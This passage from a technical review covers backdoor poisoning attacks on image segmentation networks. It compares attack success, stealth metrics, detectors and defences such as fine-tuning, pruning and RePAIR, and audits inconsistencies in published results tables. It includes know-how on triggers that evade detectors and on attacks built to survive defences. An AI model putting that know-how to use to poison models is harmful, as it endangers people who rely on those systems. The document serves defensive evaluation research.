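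None of the three segmentation papers discussed in this section reports such a count, but one of Lan and colleagues' experiments suggests how large it might be. They altered 10% of the training images using a trigger of only 15 by 15 pixels, which the network failed to learn. Its ASR was 0.77%, compared with 0.13% for the clean model, so it very rarely labelled cars as road even though it was trained on many cars labelled that way.

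The result makes sense because a segmentation model outputs the most probable class for each pixel. If nine in ten training images label cars correctly and the model cannot detect the trigger, car remains the most probable class for most car pixels. Only pixels that were already borderline should change class. The risk of such changes is greater at high poisoning rates. Zhang and colleagues altered up to half of the training images, but they report only the ASR for that experiment, so readers cannot tell how the models behaved on images without the trigger.

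### Normal output on untouched images

Li and colleagues use "stealthiness" for three requirements, and an attack can meet one but fail another. The backdoored model must behave normally on untouched images, the trigger must not greatly reduce accuracy on non-victim pixels, and the trigger itself must be unobtrusive.

CBA measures the first requirement, but only in comparison with a clean model of the same architecture. The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues show why. They ran four BadSeg attacks on three networks using BDD100K. All twelve ASRs were between 90.5% and 98.4%, so the attacks look similarly successful. Their mIoU on untouched images differs much more:

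| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.21% | 58.88% | 60.62% |
| Car to person | 62.65% | 50.53% | 57.43% |
| Car to road | 63.10% | 57.84% | 57.90% |
| Road to car | 62.60% | 49.76% | 58.73% |
| Pavement to road | 62.82% | 49.09% | 57.43% |

ConvNeXt-T loses at most 0.61 points. PSPNet loses 8.35 points under the car-to-person attack and 9.79 under the pavement-to-road attack, which is a sixth of its clean score. DeepLabV3 loses 1.9 to 3.2 points.

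Zhang and colleagues call all of these results comparable to the clean ones and conclude that the attacks "largely preserve the victim model utility". That is fair for ConvNeXt-T, but not for three of the four attacks on PSPNet. A user who knows that PSPNet normally reaches about 59% on this dataset would probably reject a model that scores 49%, even without suspecting a backdoor. The car-to-road attack lowers PSPNet's score by only about one point, so a backdoor doesn't have to damage the network this much.

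Whether a loss counts as normal depends on how much the score varies between training runs. Lan and colleagues expect the CBA to be "almost equal" to the clean model's mIoU but set no limit. Some backdoored models score higher than their clean controls, which gives a rough idea of the variation. Two of Li and colleagues' palm-attack models score 0.7 and 0.9 points higher, and one of Zhang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T models scores 1.35 points higher. Altered labels are unlikely to improve a network, so differences of about a point in either direction may well be chance. The losses on ConvNeXt-T are within that range, and the large ones on PSPNet are far outside it. Training several clean models would give a proper estimate of the variation.

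CBA is hard to interpret without a clean model's score for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also attacked three transformer-based networks, ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T, and got CBAs between 61.98% and 64.89%. They conclude that the attacks preserve utility because the scores stay above 60%, but they don't give clean scores for these networks. Their clean PSPNet would fail a 60% cut-off, while a ConvNeXt-T that had lost three points would pass.

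### Unharmed pixels on triggered images

The evaluator checks the second requirement by comparing the backdoored model's PBA with a clean model's PBA on the same triggered copy.

Li and colleagues don't report a score for the non-victim pixels alone, and their accuracy over all pixels can hide damage there. In the palm attack on DeepLabv3, the backdoored model scores 6.7 points higher than the clean one. If people fill about 9% of the pixels, that gain is consistent with no damage elsewhere. If they fill 12%, the attack alone should have added 9.3 points, so errors elsewhere must have lowered the score by about 2.6. Readers would need the true share of person pixels to tell these cases apart.

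Zhang and colleagues report PBA for their backdoored models but not for the clean ones. Subtracting PBA from CBA can't make up for the missing clean-model scores, because PBA and CBA average over different classes. In the pavement-to-road attack on PSPNet, PBA is 50.33% and CBA is 49.09%, which would suggest that the trigger improves the model.

Even without a clean PBA, these figures show that PSPNet got worse on classes the attack was not meant to affect. The clean network averages 58.88% over 19 classes, so even if it recognised pavement perfectly, its other 18 classes would average 56.6%. The backdoored network averages 50.33% over the same 18 classes on triggered images, a loss of at least six points. Separating the trigger's effect from the training's would require the backdoored model's mIoU on non-victim pixels in the benign test.

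### An inconspicuous trigger

Neither test measures whether anyone would notice the trigger. A bright pink square over a tenth of the image could produce the same ASR, PBA and CBA as a small grey sticker. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each triggered image with its original, using three standard measures of image similarity.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. For values from 0 to 255,

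PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error (MSE) is a tenth as large. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) approximates how different two images look to people by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them. Identical images score 0.

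| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black line (Li and colleagues) | 10.74 | 0.7332 | 0.2319 |
| OFBA | 28.45 | 0.9649 | 0.0278 |
| IBA | 24.53 | 0.9871 | 0.0426 |
| BadSeg, road to car | 35.03 | 0.9874 | 0.0167 |
| BadSeg, car to road | 40.44 | 0.9950 | 0.0030 |
| BadSeg, single objects | 52.27 | 0.9991 | 0.0008 |

Zhang and colleagues made all these measurements themselves, using their rebuilt versions of the older attacks. BadSeg has the best scores, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its road-to-car attack is more than 10 decibels better than IBA in PSNR but practically equal in SSIM. OFBA scores better than IBA in PSNR and LPIPS but worse in SSIM.

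The black line's PSNR of 10.74 is surprisingly low. It means that the MSE is 8.4% of the largest possible value. A black line can change a pixel by at most 255, so even if everything under it was pure white, it would have to cover at least 8.4% of the image, or about 43 rows of an image 512 pixels high. Li and colleagues' line is 8 pixels wide, so its PSNR on such an image could not fall below 18. Either the rebuilt line was much thicker than the original or the calculation differs from the usual one.

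Transparency also explains part of BadSeg's advantage. At an intensity of 0.4, the trigger changes each pixel it covers by only 40% as much as an opaque one would. This reduces the MSE to 16% of the opaque trigger's and adds 8 decibels to the PSNR, which is half of the car-to-road attack's 16-decibel lead over IBA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the trigger on paper or a sticker. An ordinary printed sticker is opaque, so it would lose this advantage, and the similarity scores of the digital images would no longer apply.

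A visible object can still be inconspicuous. A Hello Kitty picture on a wall changes the pixels considerably but would alarm few people. Lan and colleagues chose a pattern that occurs in everyday life and explicitly excluded invisible digital triggers from their study. To measure how suspicious a trigger looks, researchers would have to show people a mix of triggered and ordinary scenes and ask which ones someone had tampered with.

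The requirements can conflict when the trigger is a wall that was already in the photograph. Nothing in the image changes, so SSIM is 1, LPIPS is 0 and PSNR is infinite, which are the best possible scores. But using a real wall to make the model label everything as wall lowers accuracy on untouched images, and not only for DeepLabv3. Li and colleagues measured losses of 6.1 points for DenseASPP and 7.4 for DANet, compared with at most 0.8 points with the visible black line. A routine accuracy check would therefore be more likely to catch the attack that uses a real wall.

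### Why a high CBA doesn't mean "hard to detect"

If CBA is close to a clean model's mIoU, the backdoored model will pass a routine accuracy check. Inspecting the training data, the model's internals or the images it receives might still reveal the backdoor.

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, measures these kinds of stealth separately. It compares three attacks on a classifier of film reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews was between 91.6% and 91.8% under all three, and 91.3% without any attack, so this measure did not separate the three attacks. Their altered training texts differed much more. Human ratings of suspiciousness, where lower means less suspicious, ranged from 0.57 for an attack that imitates the style of the Bible to 0.71 for one that forces sentences into an unusual grammatical pattern. An automatic score for natural-sounding text ranged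 from 0.79 for the Bible-style attack to 0.39 for the grammatical one.

Gupta and colleagues define stealth from the point of view of a developer who reads some of the data. They acknowledge that their attack may not be stealthy if someone examines word statistics or runs a backdoor detector on the model.

The training data for a segmentation attack can be just as revealing. In the car-to-road attack, the altered label maps mark cars as road, which is easy to see when someone lays the map over the photograph. If 5% of the images are altered and a reviewer checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

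1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The finished model's CBA doesn't measure how easily a reviewer could spot the altered labels in the training data. Pixel Random Labeling, for example, scrambles labels but leaves CBA almost unchanged, and a reviewer would probably notice its speckled maps sooner than a missing car.

Researchers have to try detecting a backdoor to show that it is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods meant to detect triggered images as they reach the model. STRIP disturbs an image and measures how uncertain the predictions become, TeCo compares the effects of different image corruptions, and Beatrix checks for unusual correlations in the network's internal features. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across the nine attacks, STRIP's AUC was between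 0.43 and 0.52, and TeCo's was at most 0.61.

Beatrix did somewhat better in one case, the pavement-to-road attack. Using features of the car class, it reached an AUC of 0.655 and flagged 55 of 100 triggered images, but also 24 of 100 clean ones. For the car-to-road attack, it did no better than guessing. On ConvNeXt-T, both attacks kept CBA within 0.4 points of the clean model, so CBA did not indicate which attack Beatrix could partly detect. The three methods were designed for classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them to segmentation, so their failures don't rule out that a detector designed for segmentation would work.

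Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that produces each possible wrong label. Li and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation in segmentation, because the search has to cover every pair of victim and target classes. Their dataset has 150 classes and therefore 22,350 pairs. Cityscapes has 19 classes and only 342 pairs, so the search would still take a lot of computation but may be feasible. Li and colleagues left testing their argument to future work.

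### Why a low ASR doesn't rule out a backdoor

A low ASR applies only to the trigger, pair of classes and conditions tested. Take the red-car attack from BadSeg. Suppose red cars make up 5% of all car pixels, and the model labels 92% of their pixels as road when they carry the trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know that the attack works only on red cars puts the trigger on every car and counts all the car pixels. The ASR is then about 4.6%, which looks like a failed attack even though it succeeds on most red-car pixels.

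An evaluator who assumes the wrong target class can miss a backdoor. If the attack turns cars into people and the evaluator counts only car pixels labelled as road, the ASR may be close to zero even with the right trigger. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the whole car row of the confusion matrix in the two tests. If far fewer car pixels are labelled correctly in the triggered test, something is wrong, and the column that gains those pixels is the target class. This works for any victim class, but only if the trigger on the test images activates the backdoor.

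A working trigger can also look weak when it is tested at the wrong size or position, as the distance results for Nearest Neighbor Injection showed. An evaluator who knows the pattern but not how the attacker used it should test several sizes and distances before concluding that the model doesn't respond to it.

The training data may still be dangerous even when the attack really has failed on one model. With 1% of the Cityscapes training images altered, Lan and colleagues' basic attack had an ASR of 27.65% on DeepLabV3 but 63.47% on SegFormer. A developer who measures a low ASR on one network and reuses the data to train another could end up with a much stronger backdoor.

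## Using both tests to judge a defence

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it, or try to detect triggered images before anyone relies on the model's output. An evaluator judges such a defence by running the benign and poisoned tests on the same saved files before and after applying it. A good defence lowers the ASR to roughly the clean model's rate, restores the correct labels for the victim pixels and leaves CBA intact.

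The evaluator should also apply the defence to a clean model. People who download a model rarely know whether it has a backdoor, so they will often defend one that has none, and this run shows how much CBA they lose by doing so. If a defence takes ten points off the CBA of both the clean and the backdoored model, the loss comes from the defence rather than the backdoor.

### Where the victim pixels go

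A falling ASR means only that the model gives fewer victim pixels the target label. In the toy image with 50 road, 20 car and 30 building pixels, the backdoored model labelled 18 car pixels as road. Suppose two defences each cut that number to one. With the first defence, the model labels the other 17 pixels as car, and with the second it labels them as building. Neither defence changes the model's labels for the road and building pixels.

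| Score on the triggered image | No defence | Cars restored | Cars become building |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| PBA | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Car pixels labelled car | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| mIoU, all pixels, true labels | 56.7% | 92.6% | 53.8% |

The two defences have the same ASR and PBA, but after the second one the model still misses the cars as often as before. The mIoU against the true labels shows this. With 19 classes, though, losing one class changes the mIoU much less than it does here, so the share of victim pixels given their true label is the clearer score. The evaluator already has both numbers needed to calculate it, P_vv / Σ_j P_vj. Lan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Brosch and Maag all tested defences, but none of them reported this share.

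### Pruning and fine-tuning against IBA

Lan and colleagues tried two simple defences on DeepLabV3 models trained on Cityscapes with 20% of the images altered. Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses parts of the network that stay quiet on ordinary images. They ran 10% of the clean training images through each model, averaged the activity of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, and removed the least active channels first. For the basic attack, the scores were:

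| Channels removed | ASR | PBA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.04% | 71.19% | 73.19% |
| 1 | 91.39% | 69.87% | 71.41% |
| 5 | 89.92% | 69.45% | 71.03% |
| 15 | 87.96% | 65.04% | 66.78% |
| 30 | 84.26% | 57.05% | 57.75% |

Removing 30 channels lowers the ASR by about 9 points and the CBA by more than 15, so the model becomes useless well before the backdoor stops working. Nearest Neighbor Injection (NNI) and Pixel Random Labeling (PRL) remain even more effective, with ASRs of 93.52% and 92.72% after the same pruning.

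Removing just the least active channel lowers CBA by 1.8 points, which is surprising if that channel was idle. Pruning a clean model in the same way would show whether DeepLabV3 always loses this much and how much of the 84.26% comes from the damage.

Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little longer on clean images to try to make it forget the trigger. Lan and colleagues did this for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with 1%, 5% or 10% of the clean training images (about 30, 149 or 298 photographs), though an appendix figure gives the largest share as 15% rather than 10%.

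| ASR | No defence | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 93.04% | 91.10% | 41.68% | 7.70% |
| NNI | 95.46% | 95.20% | 59.13% | 55.08% |
| PRL | 96.75% | 95.53% | 47.12% | 29.48% |

The three attacks are within four points of each other before the defence but spread over 47 points after it. PRL starts slightly ahead of NNI and ends far behind it. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend NNI to an attacker who expects defences and can control the trigger's distance. Since NNI weakens with distance, repeating the fine-tuning test on the triggered copies for the other distance bands would show whether NNI's 55% holds only at close range.

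No table gives the CBA of Lan and colleagues' fine-tuned models, so the low ASR of 7.70% could just as well come from models that no longer segment properly as from a successful defence. When Brosch and Maag fine-tuned backdoored DeepLabV3+ models on 10% of the clean data for 10 epochs, the average mIoU on untouched images fell from 73.28% to 37.65%. The two studies' other training settings may have differed, so Lan and colleagues' models may still segment untouched images well.

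### Six defences against BadSeg

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a larger benchmark of six defences against nine attacks, using ConvNeXt-T and BDD100K. Fine-tuning, pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) are meant to produce a model without the backdoor. The other three, STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix, are detectors. The table gives the results of the first three for six of the attacks, with the strongest settings for fine-tuning (10% of the clean data) and pruning (10% of the channels).

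| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, pruning | ASR, ABL | CBA, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFBA | 78.59% | 31.24% | 77.87% | 55.42% | 58.17% |
| IBA | 83.14% | 38.67% | 82.01% | 71.77% | 58.72% |
| Car to person | 93.52% | 48.97% | 93.40% | 78.04% | 55.23% |
| Car to road | 94.28% | 52.93% | 93.41% | 77.50% | 58.83% |
| Road to car | 98.35% | 58.12% | 97.98% | 89.62% | 52.09% |
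| Pavement to road | 93.15% | 56.34% | 94.65% | 90.85% | 55.07% |

Pruning hardly changes the ASR. ABL lowers it by 2 to 23 points, and its models score 4 to 11 points below the clean model's mIoU of 63.21%. Fine-tuning roughly halves most of the ASRs, but its effect on PBA and CBA is unknown. Zhang and colleagues write that a good defence must keep both high, yet they publish only the ASR for fine-tuning and pruning.

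They also conclude that their own attacks resist fine-tuning better than older ones, because the ASRs remain 10 to 20 points above IBA's. Much of that gap existed before fine-tuning, which lowered the ASRs of IBA and the car-to-person attack about equally, by 44.5 and 44.6 points. The claim has better support for the pavement-to-road attack, which lost only 36.8 points. The recreated black-line attack of Li and colleagues started at an ASR of 18%, too low for its scores after the defence to be very informative.

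Detectors don't change the model's output, so they need other scores. One is recall, the share of triggered images that the detector flags, and the other is the share of clean images it flags by mistake. STRIP's recall was between 2% and 11%. TeCo flags images that score far enough above the average. Its recall was between 12% and 38% with the threshold at one standard deviation, and at three standard deviations it flagged no triggered images.

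The AUCs published for TeCo change with the threshold, although a normal AUC summarises all thresholds. Zhang and colleagues probably computed them from yes-or-no decisions, in which case each AUC is the average of the recall and the share of clean images that pass. TeCo's best result, a recall of 38.3% and an AUC of 0.610 for the car-to-road attack, would then mean that it also flagged about 16% of the clean images. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, TeCo would raise more than 400 false alarms for every triggered image it caught.

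To compare a detector with a repair method, the evaluator can count the victim pixels that get past it:

remaining ASR = victim pixels labelled as the target in unflagged images / all victim pixels in the triggered copy

If the flagged images contain an average share of the car pixels, TeCo reduces the car-to-road attack from 94% to about 58%. That is close to the 53% that fine-tuning achieves, but the user must discard a sixth of ordinary images.

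### RePAIR

RePAIR, which Brosch and Maag published in October 2026, corrects a backdoored model's predictions without retraining it. When the final layers label an attacked pixel as road, the features from earlier layers often still resemble those of a car, and RePAIR exploits this difference.

The defender first gives RePAIR the model and a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. For DeepLabV3+, RePAIR averages the features of the pixels that the model assigns to each class, then finds which class average each pixel most resembles. It then looks for an unusually common mismatch between that class and the model's label, such as pixels that have the features of a car but are labelled road. In SegFormer the evidence is spread over several layers, so RePAIR uses logistic regression to combine it.

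Next, RePAIR discards pool images in which the evidence for the victim class has dropped sharply and keeps the rest as references. If fewer than 24 images remain, or they cover less than 75% of the classes, RePAIR stays inactive. Otherwise, it checks each new image for pixels that carry the target label, road, but don't fit the references. It moves their features towards those of genuine victim pixels and reruns the remaining layers. If a pixel is still labelled road, RePAIR can adjust the scores of the victim and target classes directly. A final rule blocks new road labels outside the selected pixels.

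Brosch and Maag derive a limit on the ASR that remains:

ASR after ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m)r] + n

Here m is the share of attacked pixels that RePAIR misses, r is the share of the attacked pixels it selects that keep the target label, and n is the share of victim pixels that newly receive the target label. If the ASR is 95%, m is 2%, r is 1% and n is zero, an ASR of at most 2.8% remains. The formula counts a pixel as repaired once it loses the target label, even if it ends up in a third class.

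The experiments used two architectures, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer, with 10% of the training images altered. On Cityscapes, every attack that turns an object into background used cars as the object and road as the background. The table includes Segment Cleanse, an older defence that reconstructs possible triggers and then retrains part of the model on clean images.

| ASR on Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | RePAIR |
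|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA with NNI | 88.56% | 0.36% | 1.18% | 26.43% | 0.00% |
| IBA with PRL | 97.41% | 0.89% | 1.01% | 28.71% | 0.00% |
| ConSeg | 86.23% | 86.23% | 1.51% | 89.15% | 0.54% |
| OFBA | 60.83% | 0.75% | 1.10% | 45.32% | 0.00% |
| BadSeg, car to road | 95.49% | 3.31% | 2.35% | 87.39% | 0.00% |
| BadSeg, car to person | 97.03% | 94.20% | 1.00% | 86.24% | 0.00% |
| BadSeg, road to car | 96.87% | 96.85% | 0.46% | 94.11% | 0.00% |
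| BadSeg, pavement to road | 96.82% | 36.95% | 7.86% | 95.46% | 0.31% |

On DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse is slightly better than RePAIR against three of the attacks but fails completely against three others. RePAIR works against all eight, a much stronger result than any in the two earlier papers. It does worst against the attack that turns pavement into road. Even a clean model sometimes confuses those two classes, so part of the remaining 7.86% may be ordinary error.

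The average accuracy over the eight attacks, with mIoU-B and mIoU-A as the paper's names for CBA and PBA, was:

| Model | Score | No defence | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | mIoU-B | 73.28% | 74.50% |
| DeepLabV3+ | mIoU-A | 71.14% | 73.83% |
| SegFormer | mIoU-B | 75.80% | 72.30% |
| SegFormer | mIoU-A | 71.95% | 74.52% |

With RePAIR, the SegFormer models lost an average of 3.5 points on untouched images, but this average understates the usual loss because one of the eight models improved. The worst undefended model scored 48.28%, and no model scored below 53.14% with RePAIR, so that model gained at least 4.9 points. The other seven must have lost at least 4.7 points on average.

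The ASRs of 0.00% may be related to this loss. Even a clean model labels a few car pixels as road, and a defence that brings the error rate below that level may make the model label too many pixels as car, including some that are road. Running RePAIR on a clean SegFormer would test this, but Brosch and Maag don't report running it on a clean model of either architecture.

The RePAIR paper describes its results as a recovery of the attacked classes, citing the high mIoU-A. That score excludes the victim pixels, so it can't show whether the model labels car pixels as car again. It probably does, because RePAIR pushes pixels towards the victim class specifically, but confirming this would require measuring the share of car pixels labelled as car.

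ABL damaged the SegFormer models even more than the DeepLabV3+ ones. It cut ConSeg's ASR from 89.15% to 0.71%, almost as low as RePAIR did. But none of the eight SegFormer models trained with ABL scored above 31.3% on untouched images, while a clean SegFormer model scored 80.46%.

### Defences against attacks that barely worked

A defence can only be tested against a backdoor that works. On ADE20K, the third dataset, the ASRs without a defence were between 2.4% and 4.9%, so Brosch and Maag sensibly didn't run RePAIR there. They were less strict with PASCAL VOC, where the attacks were meant to make models label people as background. IBA with NNI reached an ASR of only 4.83% on SegFormer, below the highest ADE20K score, yet they include its fall to 0.12% in RePAIR's results.

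Only the OFBA and BadSeg attacks worked well on VOC. On DeepLabV3+, RePAIR lowered OFBA's success rate from 99.71% to 8.51% and BadSeg's from 92.14% to 19.67%, which was RePAIR's worst result anywhere. Brosch and Maag explain that the VOC background class covers everything from walls to grass, so ordinary confusion between people and background can mask the pattern that RePAIR looks for. On SegFormer, both attacks fell to 0.5% or less. Brosch and Maag report accuracy on VOC only after the repair, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost there.

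The attacks are weak partly because of how they were rebuilt. Brosch and Maag's version of NNI reached an ASR of 12.21% on VOC with DeepLabV3+, whereas Lan and colleagues reported 97.99% with DeepLabV3 at the same 10% poisoning rate. Lan and colleagues used an enlarged training set of 10,582 images, so they altered about 1,058. Brosch and Maag list 1,464 training images, which would mean about 146 altered images. An evaluator who rebuilds an attack should first check that its ASR without a defence is close to the original figure.

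### What the defender may know

The evaluator has to know the trigger and the victim class to run the poisoned test, but the defence should receive neither. None of the defences above needs them, though they do need other things that a real defender may not have.

| Defence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Clean images with labels |
| Pruning | Clean images and access to the network's channels |
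| Segment Cleanse | Clean images, 1,000 in the RePAIR comparison |
| ABL | The training data and control over training |
| RePAIR | Unlabelled images and access to the internal features |

Abbasi and colleagues divide defences into those used during training and those used afterwards. ABL belongs to the first group, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it. Requiring a thousand clean images is also demanding, since the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975.

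A test can by accident give a defence information it wouldn't have in use. When Zhang and colleagues adapted Beatrix, they grouped images by the largest class in the true label map, which a camera in a moving car doesn't have. An evaluator who tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest ASR has in effect used the trigger to tune the defence. Brosch and Maag say they fixed RePAIR's settings without using the ASR or the true pair of classes.

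RePAIR searches a pool of images for disagreement between features and labels. A backdoor that is inactive on ordinary images should cause very little disagreement in them, so RePAIR may need some triggered images in the pool to find the right pair. A defender with only clean photographs might get no protection. An evaluator should run RePAIR with pools that contain different shares of triggered images, including none, and keep the test images out of every pool.

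### An attacker who anticipates the defence

None of the three papers tested an attacker who knew about the defence and designed the backdoor to survive it. BadSeg, which tunes its trigger so that a network learns it easily, appeared seven months before RePAIR. The ASRs measured after RePAIR are therefore for attackers who were not expecting it.

This matters because RePAIR depends on traces of the victim class in the internal features. Brosch and Maag prove that, if RePAIR has found the right pair of classes, the share of attacked pixels it misses is at most the share that lack these traces. If an attack with an initial ASR of 95% erased the traces from 60% of the attacked pixels, the upper limit on the ASR after repair would rise to at least 57%, even if RePAIR repaired all the other pixels. The actual ASR could be lower, since RePAIR also uses other cues. Publishing the share of attacked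 pixels without traces for each attack would show how much room an informed attacker has to evade RePAIR.

A proper evaluation would train new backdoored models to evade the defence and run the same two tests on them. Without the defence, their CBA would still have to be close to the clean model's.

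## Checking a published results table

The main results table in the IBA paper supports the claims that the attack makes most cars disappear from the model's output once enough training images are altered, and that the model's accuracy on everything else hardly changes. Readers can check much of this by subtracting scores and comparing the paper's tables. The next table gives Lan and colleagues' scores for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, in per cent. Each cell lists the scores for the basic attack, Nearest Neighbor Injection (NNI) and Pixel Random Labeling (PRL), in that order.

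| Poisoning rate | ASR: basic / NNI / PRL | PBA: basic / NNI / PRL | CBA: basic / NNI / PRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (one clean model) | 0.13 | 71.43 | 73.56 |
| 1% | 27.65 / 54.89 / 66.89 | 71.35 / 70.97 / 71.09 | 73.35 / 72.97 / 73.09 |
| 3% | 43.24 / 65.72 / 85.32 | 71.08 / 70.98 / 71.07 | 73.08 / 72.98 / 73.07 |
| 5% | 62.13 / 82.45 / 92.46 | 71.20 / 71.08 / 71.30 | 73.20 / 73.08 / 73.30 |
| 10% | 72.31 / 87.06 / 95.14 | 71.37 / 71.29 / 71.06 | 73.37 / 73.29 / 73.06 |
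| 15% | 82.33 / 94.57 / 96.12 | 70.80 / 71.15 / 70.83 | 72.80 / 73.15 / 72.83 |
| 20% | 93.04 / 95.46 / 96.75 | 71.19 / 71.02 / 70.49 | 73.19 / 73.02 / 72.49 |

PRL at 20% has the highest ASR and also the largest losses, 0.94 points of PBA and 1.07 points of CBA compared with the clean model.

Papers often change between versions, so it is worth comparing them before relying on a figure. Here the preprint and the conference paper have the same scores and the same irregularities, which are described below. The preprint, unlike the conference paper, includes the detail that when the attacker can place the trigger freely, the evaluation always puts it on an object around the victim pixels. That fits the earlier inference that the headline scores come from triggers within 60 pixels of a car.

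### Subtracting PBA from CBA

PBA and CBA are measured on different images and averaged over different classes, so the gap between them should vary a little from model to model. In the table above, PBA is exactly 2.00 points below CBA in all 18 backdoored entries. The gap is also 2.00 points for all three methods at a poisoning rate of 7%, which appears only in the appendix. For the clean model, the gap is 2.13 points.

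Lan and colleagues attribute the lower PBA to uneven performance across classes, which affects PBA because it leaves out the victim class. As the clean model's scores showed earlier, this explains only part of the gap, and it doesn't predict that the gap would be constant.

The gap does vary elsewhere in the paper, for the same network and dataset:

| Experiment | Entries | CBA minus PBA |
|---|---|---|
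| Main table, basic attack, NNI and PRL | 18 | 2.00 in every entry |
| Main table, NNI and PRL together | 6 | 1.57 to 2.41 |
| Test triggers more than 60 pixels from a car | 9 | 1.73 to 2.03 |
| Apple or conference logo as the trigger | 6 | 1.07 to 1.93 |
| Training triggers that may straddle two classes | 9 | 1.74 to 2.32 |

Lan and colleagues don't comment on the constant gap, and the printed figures can't show how it arose.

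For the other two networks, PBA on Cityscapes is higher than CBA, by 0.38 to 1.05 points for PSPNet and 5.12 to 6.04 points for SegFormer. Cars are the victim class in every case, so uneven class performance could explain the results only if cars were among the best-recognised classes for DeepLabV3 and among the worst for SegFormer. Even if SegFormer never recognised a car, leaving the class out would raise its score by only about 4.1 points (73.5/18). Masking the car pixels could raise PBA further, but only if the network had mislabelled many of them.

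### Looking for repeated rows

The appendix also gives the full scores for PASCAL VOC. Its 21 PBA values for DeepLabV3 on VOC are identical, in the same order, to the 21 CBA values for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. The 21 PBA values for PSPNet on VOC are identical to that network's PBA values on Cityscapes. The two datasets have different images, different classes and mostly different poisoning rates, so matches to two decimal places are unexpected. On VOC the gap between CBA and PBA is also constant, at 1.50 points for DeepLabV3 and 2.00 for PSPNet. Until somebody confirms the VOC PBA values, they shouldn't count as separate evidence that the attack doesn't affect predictions for other pixels.

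The appendix's table of Cityscapes distance results also repeats values. For PRL, the 5% and 10% poisoning rows are identical in all 12 cells, which cover three networks and four distance bands. Doubling the number of altered images would normally change at least some of the values.

### Finding the same experiment twice

Papers often print a result in more than one place, which gives readers another check. These four ASRs should each have a single value:

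| Experiment | Main table, full scores or main distance table | Elsewhere in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack, DeepLabV3, Cityscapes, 10% | 72.31% | 73.21% and 78.61% |
| PRL, DeepLabV3, Cityscapes, 5%, trigger 120–150 pixels away | 90.75% | 83.55% |
| Basic attack, DeepLabV3, VOC, 2% | 7.70% | 6.54% |
| Basic attack, PSPNet, VOC, 3% | 34.51% | 71.74% |

The last row matters most. NNI's ASR in that setting is 85.99% in both places, but the basic attack's ASR differs, so NNI's lead is either 51 or 14 percentage points.

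The comparison with the Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA) has a similar problem. The caption and the text both give a poisoning rate of 10%, but the IBA scores are 62.13%, 82.45% and 92.46%, which the main table lists under 5%. The main table's scores for 10% are 72.31%, 87.06% and 95.14%. If OFBA's ASR of 60.08% comes from 10% poisoning, the basic attack should lead by 12 points instead of 2. If it comes from 5%, the comparison uses the same rate for both attacks, but the caption and text are wrong. The basic attack leads either way, though the two attacks put their triggers in different kinds of places.

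Labels need checking as well as numbers. In an experiment that let training triggers cover the victim, Lan and colleagues list the ordinary IBA model at 1% poisoning with a PBA of 73.35% and a CBA of 71.35%, the reverse of the main table. The same table also mixes percentages with fractions such as 0.732. For the basic attack in the filmed street test, the PBA and CBA values in the table are swapped in the text, so it is unclear whether accuracy on the rest of the scene was 1.27 points higher or lower with the printed trigger in view.

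Finally, a reader can check a paper's text against its reported numbers. The caption for the overlapping triggers describes their ASR as slightly better than ordinary IBA's, but the printed ASR is lower at six of the seven poisoning rates, by at most 0.44 points. The main text reports a 95% ASR from altering about 7% of the Cityscapes training images. With PRL, this holds for PSPNet (95.63%) and SegFormer (96.74%), but DeepLabV3 reaches 93.52% at 7% and passes 95% only at 10%. These errors are small and don't affect the broader conclusions.

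### Which conclusions still hold

The claim that IBA can make DeepLabV3 label most cars as road is well supported. The model's ASR rises from 0.13% when clean to more than 93% for every method at 20% poisoning, and the disagreements in the table above are far too small to explain that increase. They also don't overturn PRL's advantage over the basic attack at moderate poisoning rates. At 5%, PRL leads by 30 points in the main table and by 28 if the lower appendix figure is correct.

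The claim of unchanged accuracy is harder to assess because it depends on differences of about a point. CBA supports it reasonably well for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. Lan and colleagues give no clean-model scores for PSPNet, SegFormer or any of the VOC models, so readers can't tell how much accuracy those models lost.

PBA supports the claim less well. If PBA is always CBA minus 2.00, the column adds no information about triggered images beyond what readers could work out from the benign test. The gap isn't constant for the models that combine NNI and PRL, whose PBA is between 71.03% and 71.34%, against 71.43% for the clean model. This suggests that the trigger does little harm to other pixels, though the evidence is only six entries from the same paper. The confusion matrices from the original tests would settle the question.

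### How much the score depends on the test images

Even a table without irregularities can give a false impression of precision. Suppose 500 test images contain 13 million car pixels and the ASR is 93%. If every pixel were an independent trial, the standard error would be

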